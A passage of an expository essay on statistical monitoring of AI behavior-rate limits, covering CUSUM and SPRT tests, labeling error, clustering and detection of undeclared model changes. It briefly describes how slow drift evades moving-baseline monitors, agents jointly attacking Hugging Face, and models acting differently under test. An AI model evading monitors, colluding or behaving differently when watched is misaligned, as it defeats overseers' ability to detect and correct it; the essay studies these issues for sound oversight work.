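The two tests with the earliest signals are repeated significance tests, and their high false-alarm rates are a known effect of testing the data repeatedly. The rules about clusters of deaths almost never raise a false alarm, but they would miss a steady excess of deaths. The series began badly, with 12 of 28 patients dying in 1987 and 1988. The SPRT and the CUSUM first signaled in 1990, within one operation of each other. Mortality then fell to 8% in 1991. A chart kept at the time would have prompted an investigation ten years before the suspension.

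The signals at the end are harder to interpret. The SPRT had already reached its decision in 1990, so its later path strictly has no meaning as a test. By the 30-day definition, five of the last ten patients had died, not eight. The benchmark was also doubtful, since published national figures ranged from 9% to about 12%. The CRAM chart, which can also adjust for each patient's risk, showed about twice as many deaths as expected in the last operations, but there were too few cases to calculate control limits for that comparison.

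At 15% mortality, the CUSUM ran for an average of 3,662 operations before signaling. The paper gives an average of 29 operations after a rise to 20%, but that can't be right given its reported settings. The total had to climb by 9.4 and would gain only 0.025 per operation on average, which implies a wait of nearly 300 operations. In a unit that does about 25 operations a year, even a well-designed chart therefore needs most of the program's lifetime to detect a one-third rise in mortality.

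Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that no one can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after the bad results are known. At the end, four of the seven tests were negative and three were positive, so either side could have found an expert whose method supported its case. An agency that monitors AI systems can avoid that dispute by publishing its increments and threshold before the first observation.

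### When the baseline moves

A legal limit gives the inspector a fixed baseline. Most researchers who apply these methods to AI must estimate one, and the results are often fragile. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor a fairness gap in clinical risk models across 48 simulated runs. At the middle of three thresholds, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper recommends a run-length target rather than a default threshold, with the target fixed in advance, calibrated on the population where the model is used, and recalibrated whenever that population changes.

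Settings also transfer poorly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other language models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other. Results are better within a single reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a CUSUM on learned scores flagged the start of fabricated text after 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text) in the cases it caught, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3.

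Groups of AI agents are harder to monitor because their normal behavior changes as they learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. The monitoring method reduced the group's behavior to one number per step and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its earlier average.

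A band calculated once, from steps 100 to 300, caused repeated false alarms because ordinary learning soon carried the group outside it. Recalculating the band from the latest 200 steps removed most of those alarms. One agent was then made to start giving a planted response at step 400, eventually 75% of the time. The moving band exposed the change when the agent switched within 10 steps. When the agent switched over 800 steps, the band drifted with it, and the other agents' accuracy declined with little warning.

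Helm and colleagues prove that any lasting shift becomes undetectable once it fills the whole reference window. A CUSUM doesn't solve this problem, whether its baseline moves or stays fixed. With a moving baseline, it keeps only the evidence gathered while the shift was entering the window, and an adversary can keep each step's change too small to count. With a fixed baseline, legitimate learning accumulates as evidence and raises false alarms. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their evidence comes from simulations with simplified agents, and they computed each step's position partly from later data, which a live monitor wouldn't have. Still, the argument about the reference window is simple and probably applies far beyond their setup.

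An inspector enforcing a behavior-rate limit should therefore keep p0 fixed in the CUSUM, however much the system learns. A system that has drifted to 2 violations per 1,000 is over the limit whether the cause was an attack, a new group of users or legitimate adaptation. If the inspector instead compared each quarter with the previous one, an operator could let the rate grow by 5% a quarter and double in three and a half years without a noticeable jump.

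### After an alarm

An alarm is reason to suspect that the rate has risen. Xie lists responses including an audit, human review and suspending a feature, all of which are reasonable on suspicion alone. A finding of breach requires more evidence, because even with an average run length of one million, a system exactly at the limit has about a 23% chance of at least one alarm in ten years of reviewing.

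The inspector also cannot turn the alarm into a finding by citing the evidence behind it. In the invented record, the CUSUM of 4.63 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 103, which would have been enough for a finding at the 1% level if the inspector had planned from the outset to start counting after observation 5,000. But the CUSUM uses that starting point because the record looked worst from there.

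The solution is to begin a new SPRT using only observations collected after the alarm. Because this test has a 1% risk of a false finding, the inspector can use a more sensitive alarm. With h at 3, a system at the limit would trigger a false alarm about every two and a half years, but a false finding only about once in 300 years. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 5,900 observations on average, and the new test takes about 10,400 more. An agency that moves staff to the case and reviews 2,000 conversations a week instead of 500 could finish the new test in about five weeks.

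## What counts as an observation

Every test described so far starts from labeled observations. Someone must first decide what to count, how to label it and where to collect it, and any of these decisions can change whether a system's measured rate exceeds the limit.

### Replies, conversations, tasks and incidents

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Those figures describe users rather than the model, but a prohibited model behavior that was equally common would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000 if each user counted as one observation, and fall well below it if each message did.

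Published results sometimes mix two units, prompts and responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses in four cases. Counted by prompt, the rate has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

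A limit per conversation is harder to meet for services with long conversations. If each reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a violation, a conversation of ten replies has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a conversation of a hundred replies has a 1% chance. An operator could meet such a limit by cutting conversations short, without improving the replies. A limit per reply is easier to meet for an agent that posts harmless progress messages, because they add to the number of replies without adding violations.

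Xie argues that the unit of observation should be the whole interaction trajectory, which consists of the prompts, the responses and any feedback from users or tools. Each of these can shape the next prompt, so replies are not independent observations. The result that matters, such as a diagnosis or a sequence of actions, may also take several replies to produce. For example, a model could give prohibited instructions in small pieces, none of which is a violation by itself. Xie's paper is a short position piece without data, but its argument seems a good reason to judge whole conversations and tasks, even if the legal limit is set per reply.

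Violations by groups of agents are the hardest to count. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working in separate test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026) investigated with the evaluator METR and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An inspector could record that as one violation or as 700. In the running example, one violation would add 0.69 to the log-evidence, while 700 would add 485, about a hundred times what a finding requires.

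The agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions to join were hardly independent. The attack is weak evidence about how often such a system *starts* something like this, and counting it 700 times would greatly overstate that evidence. The number still matters for measuring harm. A sensible rule would count linked violations as one incident, limit the number of incidents per thousand tasks, and separately limit the size of each incident. It would also have to define "linked" in advance, because operators have an incentive to merge violations into fewer incidents.

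### Clustering and effective sample size

Replies in the same conversation tend to be alike, which statisticians call clustering. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if replies in one conversation are no more alike than replies from different conversations, and 1 if all replies in a conversation get the same label. When violations are rare, ρ = 0.3 means that if one reply in a conversation is a violation, any other reply in it has about a 30% chance of being one too.

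The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish. For clusters of m observations it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. If the inspector reads 1,700 whole conversations, the 17,000 replies in them provide as much information as about 4,600 independent replies.

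An inspector who ignores clustering will accuse too many compliant systems. In the fixed-sample test with a cutoff of 28 violations, this amount of clustering raises the false-finding risk from 1% to roughly 10%. The risk can be even higher with the SPRT. If the correlation is 1, a bad conversation consists of ten violations in a row, which together add 6.93 to the log-evidence. That is enough to move it from just above the lower boundary past the upper one, so a single bad conversation among the first 229 would produce a finding. A system exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of that. The open-ended test's guarantee also doesn't hold when violations come in such bursts.

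Clustering can be far stronger than in this example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9, so the benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

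The simplest remedy is to draw single replies at random from the whole log. If a service has millions of conversations, a sample of 5,000 replies will rarely include two from the same conversation. However, a reviewer often has to read a whole conversation to judge one reply. If the conversation has ten replies, labeling the other nine then takes little extra time. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten replies provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, so discarding nine of them wastes useful data.

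The inspector can use all ten replies in a conversation by treating the conversation as one observation whose value is the share of replies that are violations. In the betting game, a conversation in which every reply is a violation doubles the inspector's money once instead of ten times, and a conversation with one violation in ten replies raises it by about 10%. The guarantee holds as long as the expected share, given the past, is at or below the limit. If conversations differ greatly in length, the inspector has to weight them by length, since the average share no longer equals the rate per reply.

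### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly an anytime-valid monitor can fail when its assumptions don't hold. They attached one to software that continually corrected the forecasts of three time-series models on five data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. They tested three versions of the software and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 135 runs. At an alpha of 5%, at most about seven runs should have raised a false alarm. All 135 raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 per run.

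The monitored scores violated the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally probable. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and the models made a new forecast at every step. Successive forecasts were therefore scored on outcomes that shared 95 of their 96 values, and one unusual value could affect 96 scores in a row. On artificial exchangeable data, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

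Some of the alarms may have been justified, because weather and traffic change and Han and Qu did not claim that the streams were stable. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of overlap by simulating data in which nothing changed and varying only whether successive forecasts shared outcomes. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without shared outcomes and in 58 or 59 with them. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed. When the forecasting software was still learning, the same spacing reduced the alarms but gave no guarantee.

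The tests for a behavior-rate limit don't assume exchangeability, and Han and colleagues note that other e-processes can test other hypotheses. But a badly designed dashboard could recreate the problem by counting the same conversation repeatedly. Suppose it checks after every conversation whether the last 100 included a violation, and enters each result as a new observation. One violation would count 100 times. Each conversation should enter the evidence record only once.

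### Errors in labeling

No agency can read ten million conversations a day, so it will be tempted to let a classifier label them. Suppose a system violates the rule in 0.5 of every 1,000 conversations, which is half the limit. The classifier catches 80% of violations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of clean conversations (its specificity). In a million conversations, it flags 400 of the 500 real violations and about 1,000 of the 999,500 clean conversations. The system therefore appears to run at 1.4 per 1,000, well over the limit, and about seven in ten flags are false. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula:

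apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With perfect labels, the SPRT would find this system in breach less than once in 100,000 tests. With this classifier's labels, the chance would be about a quarter for the SPRT and about two thirds for the open-ended test with a fixed alternative. The 1% false-finding risk accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a classifier that is wrong in the same direction every week.

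Classifier errors can also hide a breach. If a classifier never flags a clean conversation but catches only 40% of violations, a system running at twice the limit of 1 per 1,000 appears to run at 0.8 per 1,000.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example it gives 0.0004/0.799, or 0.5 per 1,000, which is correct. But the inspector has to know the sensitivity and specificity to use it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a sample that people have also labeled and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both.

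For rare violations, that sample has to be very large. If people check 17,000 clean conversations, uncertainty about the specificity alone leaves a margin of about ±0.6 per 1,000 on the corrected rate. Reading 17,000 random conversations and counting the violations would leave a margin of about ±0.3 per 1,000. With too few checks, the corrected rate can even be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity on one dataset was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

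It takes much less work to have people check every *flagged* conversation and count only the violations they confirm. If the reviewers are right, the confirmed rate can't exceed the true rate, so the false-finding guarantee still holds. The test is slower, though, because missed violations aren't counted. With 80% sensitivity, a system at twice the limit has 1.6 confirmed violations per 1,000 conversations, and the open-ended test needs about 45,000 conversations on average instead of 12,500. But people have to read only about 120 of them. This seems the best arrangement for an agency with direct access to logs.

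If people review only the conversations that the classifier flags, they could miss a new kind of violation that it doesn't recognize, and the confirmed violation rate would then be misleadingly low. People therefore need to read some unflagged conversations as well. In the example, only about 1 in 10,000 of those contains a violation, so the agency can't measure the missed violations precisely and can only hope to notice a large failure.

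A classifier's error rates can also differ from one model to another. Fiedler had two AI judges grade answers to biology questions from two models. He measured the judges' quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one appear worse with high confidence. An agency that has checked its classifier on one operator's system can't assume the error rates will be the same on another's.

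Asking the same judge to rate an item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Human labels can also be wrong. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's responses in difficult mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement should be higher on ordinary conversations, but if the limit is 1 in 1,000, a reviewer who wrongly marks even 1 clean conversation in 1,000 doubles the apparent rate of a system at that limit. For some behavior, the right label can't be known at first. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that in fraud detection and medicine the true outcome may arrive months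 after the decision.

### Where the sample comes from

A random sample of live traffic estimates the rate that a behavior-rate limit covers. User reports and staged tests estimate other quantities, which can differ greatly from that rate.

Staged tests use prompts that someone has written or selected, often because they are likely to cause failures. OpenAI's automated tests rated the August 2025 version of GPT-5 27% compliant and its successor 92% compliant on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations. That is an 89% drop in failures. In live traffic, the company estimated a 65% drop in failures for difficult conversations on the same subject.

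Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to real attacks. Regardless of that measurement, Kaur argues, a perfect score on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate on another unless there is some reason to think the two sets are alike. xAI also warned that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

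Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well randomly sampled traffic and prompts chosen for their difficulty predict a model's behavior in use. For the random sample, they drew user turns from ChatGPT traffic, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted violations with an AI grader. In 13 cases, the live rate of some prohibited content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7, which is about as many as guessing would get right.

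The method's rate estimates could still be far off. It predicted 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live environment well enough. An inspector therefore can't replace live observations with simulated ones.

Even a "random sample of live traffic" may leave out a lot. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Those were reasonable choices for research, but under a legal limit the operator shouldn't decide which traffic the inspector can sample. If violations are concentrated in the excluded traffic, the sample will understate the overall violation rate, however precise the test is.

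OpenAI notes that staged tests are better for severe behavior that is too rare to appear in a sample. If a violation occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of feasible size is unlikely to contain one. A behavior-rate limit is therefore unsuitable for ruling out such behavior.

User reports take little effort to collect and sometimes alert an inspector to a problem nobody had thought of, but they don't measure a rate. If users report one violation in 50 and press coverage raises that to one in 25, the number of reports doubles even though the system hasn't changed. Users also don't report harm they enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude conversations flagged as potentially disempowering received a higher share of positive ratings than Claude conversations in general.

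### A changing mix of requests

The overall violation rate can rise even when the system treats every kind of request as before. In the earlier example, 5% of conversations concerned medication, and violations occurred in 1 of every 100 of these and 1 of every 10,000 others. If the share of medication conversations doubles to 10%, the overall rate rises from 0.6 to 1.09 per 1,000, which puts the system over the limit.

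Surgeons have long had the same problem, because those who take the sickest patients lose more of them. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adjusted the CUSUM for each patient's risk. They used the records of 6,994 heart operations at one British center from 1992 to 1998, in which 461 patients (6.6%) died within 30 days of surgery. They used data from the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Their chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled. If a patient's estimated risk is p, a death adds ln(2/(1+p)) to the running total, and survival subtracts ln(1+p). A death therefore adds 0.67 at the lowest estimated risk but only 0.26 at a risk of about 54%.

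The adjustment removed two signals from the chart. Without it, the chart signaled in late 1994 that one experienced surgeon was doing unusually badly, and in early 1995 that trainee surgeons, with a death rate of 2.5%, were doing unusually well. The trainees had been given easier patients, and when one of their operations ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior's record.

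*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, the hospital study that reset its totals each year, applied a risk-adjusted SPRT to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The state's annual reports had identified excess deaths in 5 of 83 hospital-years. The SPRT flagged all five, plus one that the state had not. The paper reports 79 correct negatives out of 80, but 83 hospital-years minus 5 leaves only 78 negatives. Four of the five excesses came from one hospital in consecutive years, so the perfect detection record covers only two hospitals.

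The test used records that state staff had already checked by hand, and such records would not be available for live monitoring. But the public learned of the first hospital's first bad year at least two years after the operations, and a running test on less thoroughly checked data could have warned the hospital much sooner.

An AI regulator could use the same method by setting an expected rate for each kind of request. With expected rates of 10 per 1,000 for medication and 0.1 per 1,000 for everything else, a clean medication conversation would subtract about 0.01 from the log-evidence, and any other clean conversation would subtract about 0.0001. A violation in either group would add just under 0.7. The total would then no longer rise just because medication conversations made up a larger share of the traffic.

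Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose of the limit. The adjusted test checks whether the system handles comparable requests worse than expected, so it can fairly compare a medical service with a recipe service. The unadjusted test measures whether the public is receiving too many violations. If the law limits the overall rate, a system at 1.09 per 1,000 is in breach, and its operator should have improved the medication answers as demand for them grew.

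If a regulator does adjust, it should set the expected rates itself. Steiner and colleagues estimated theirs from the center's own record, which works for detecting a change but would give an operator with a known weakness a higher allowed rate. The categories also need to be hard to manipulate. The surgical risk score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the arteries, partly because surgeons judge these themselves and could exaggerate them to make their results look better than predicted. An operator that sorts its own conversations into high-risk and low-risk groups could exaggerate their risk in the same way.

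## Which model updates and configuration changes interrupt the record

Operators change their AI systems often, and after a change, part of the evidence record describes a system that no longer exists. Suppose a system commits violations at a rate of 3 per 1,000 conversations, and its operator repairs it after 4,000 conversations have been reviewed. The log-evidence will then average about 4.3, so in the open-ended test a single violation by the repaired version could trigger a finding of breach.

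That finding would be correct. The test evaluates the claim that every observation had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a violation, whichever version produced it, and here that claim was false. But the finding wouldn't show which version broke the limit. A regulator who wants to act against the current version needs to know when it replaced the previous one, however the regulator treats the older evidence.

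### What belongs to the tested system

The tested system is everything under the operator's control that affects the probability of each output for a given request. That includes the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). It also includes the sampling settings, the filters on requests and replies, the tools the model can use, the sources it can search, and the software and hardware that run it. A definition limited to the weights would be easier to check, but it would exclude nearly every incident described below.

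Under the broad definition, a one-line prompt edit or a new safety filter creates a different system. A filter that blocks half of all prohibited replies halves the violation rate, even though the model's own output doesn't change. The inspector therefore has to sample the replies users receive. The same filter could raise the rate of another limited behavior, such as refusing harmless requests.

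Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and money. It counts as a change because the model's outputs may differ, even though the operator can truthfully say that it is still the same model.

Hardware is a harder case because a model's output probabilities vary even when nothing has changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the same one-letter prompt to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages. "The same system" therefore has to mean one with the same distribution of outputs, and a move to new chips counts as a change only if it shifts that distribution.

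For a system that searches the web, it seems sensible to treat the list of sources and the rules for using them as part of the system, and the pages themselves as outside input, like the requests. Such a system finds new pages every minute, so if each one counted as a change, no record would last an hour.

### The Grok prompt incidents

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, misbehaved three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. In February, Fortune (2025) reported, an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users found the line because xAI let them read the prompt.

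In the early hours of 14 May, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how Grok then spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

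The July incident, which was worse, began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to the code around the model started adding outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting, until xAI switched it off on X about 16 hours later. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI removed lines and reran the system to trace the behavior to three instructions. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

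The last two don't mention hate speech, and a reviewer reading them beforehand could easily have judged them harmless. According to xAI, they led Grok to match whatever extremist views it found in the thread. A rule that interrupts the record only when an edit mentions the limited behavior would have missed most of this change.

xAI (2025) stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. An auditor watching only the model that xAI sold to developers would have seen nothing. A register of published prompts might not have helped either. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. He also pointed out that xAI updated its public copy by hand. Nor was this the only prompt change that week, since xAI also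 removed a separate directive on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Short episodes like these make up little of a routine sample. An inspector who reviews 500 conversations a week, drawn evenly around the clock, would have about 48 from those 16 hours. To find a breach from those 48 alone, the inspector would need seven violations, or about 15% of the replies.

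### Changes behind a single model name

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its Claude models perform worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the company's coding tool and two related products in March and April 2026.

| Change | When it was active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
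| Requests sent to servers set up for longer inputs | From 5 August 2025, with fixes from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Faulty setting on servers using one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Code change that exposed a compiler bug | Late August to 12 September 2025 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |
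| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions that had been idle for an hour |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic attributed none of these to a change in the weights. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the company found the 3% drop only when it removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. In both years, users complained before the company's own tests showed a problem. Anthropic described a loss of quality but didn't report any effect on prohibited behavior, so these cases show how often a system changes but not whether those changes lead to breaches.

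The 2026 changes also show why an inspector can't treat every change as an interruption. They began or ended on six dates within seven weeks. At 500 reviews a week, the longest gap between consecutive dates would have yielded about 1,600 observations. The SPRT needs at least 2,290 to reach its lower boundary and about 10,000 on average to catch a system at twice the limit, so a test restarted at each date could not be expected to finish.

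The 2025 routing error poses a different problem, because several variants were running at once under the name "Claude Sonnet 4". Anthropic serves its models on three kinds of chip and through two other companies' platforms. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Misrouting was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

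Suppose the normal servers had a violation rate of 0.5 per 1,000 and the wrong ones had a rate of 5 per 1,000. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would be about 0.54 per 1,000, well within the limit. With 16% misrouted, it would be 1.22, over the limit, even though neither variant had changed. If the limit applies to a model name, the way an operator divides traffic among variants is part of the tested system. An inspector can judge the variants separately only if the operator logs which variant produced each reply.

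### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders usually see only an endpoint, the address where other people's programs reach a company's model. Chauvin and colleagues' test for changes at an endpoint is very cheap. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens. Some services report these for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

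The auditor does this repeatedly in two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged over all the tokens. To judge whether the statistic is large, the auditor shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recalculates it after each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles produce a larger statistic than the original data, the p-value is 1%.

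One letter is enough because most changes to a model alter nearly all of its weights, which slightly shifts its response to every prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that hourly queries would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The test was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller adjustments.

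In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test for model changes using only the output, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token then appears every time.

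To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later collects three more answers to each. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to any given prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five only about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly monitoring costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

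Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer answers. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an endpoint and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. They count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, tokens should match about as often between the sources as within each one. In simulations, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77%.

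The test's power varied greatly with the kind of quantization. A variant that compared characters instead of tokens always detected one Llama model stored in a 4-bit format, but it detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. An operator could therefore quantize a model in a way that this test would almost never detect, though a change that small may not affect the violation rate either.

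### How often systems change without notice

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to track 189 endpoints from ten providers, querying each hourly for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same.

About 150 of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, which explains only part of that imbalance. Those endpoints averaged about 1.1 suspected changes a year, compared with about 0.3 for the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

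The researchers could not confirm that any of the 37 changes was real. They also could not use the shuffling test's p-value directly, because hourly checks at the 1% level on 189 endpoints would produce about 45 false alarms a day on average. Instead, they flagged a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. That rule is strict, but nobody knows its false-alarm rate or how many changes it missed. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

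In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models to see whether providers served the model they advertised. They found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimization that could alter outputs.

The border-input study monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. One of these matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who checked only the model name would not have known about the change.

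If changes occur at random at the lower of these rates, 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one during a five-month SPRT is about 30%. An inspector should therefore expect some undeclared changes and can't rely on the operator's list.

### A difference in outputs need not be a difference in the rate

All three tests check for any change in an endpoint's outputs, but an inspector enforcing a behavior-rate limit needs to know whether one rare behavior has become more or less common. A test can flag a change that didn't affect that behavior's rate, or miss one that did.

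One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was probably superficial. The probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, which suggests a change to the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had almost the same accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

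A rate can also change without any of these tests detecting it. For example, a filter that acts only on questions about weapons has no effect on the answer to "x", so removing it could multiply the violation rate without changing the log-probabilities.

The auditor can instead test for a change in the limited behavior itself. In Gao and colleagues' framework, the auditor chooses which features of the answers to compare, and one option is whether an answer passes an automatic check. If the feature is "contains a violation", the test compares violation rates, but it loses the sensitivity that let it work with few answers. To tell a version at 1 violation per 1,000 from one at 2 per 1,000, with a 1% false-alarm risk and a 10% chance of missing the difference, an auditor needs about 39,000 labeled conversations from each version. The log-probability test needs about ten one-token answers from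 each period.

A test that takes few resources is therefore a good way to detect that something has changed and when. It can't establish that the change matters for the limit, and an operator would be right to object if an inspector treated a detected change as evidence of a breach.

### Legal tests of when a change matters

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

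Companies that build on someone else's model also have to consider this rule. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations, according to the newsletter datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

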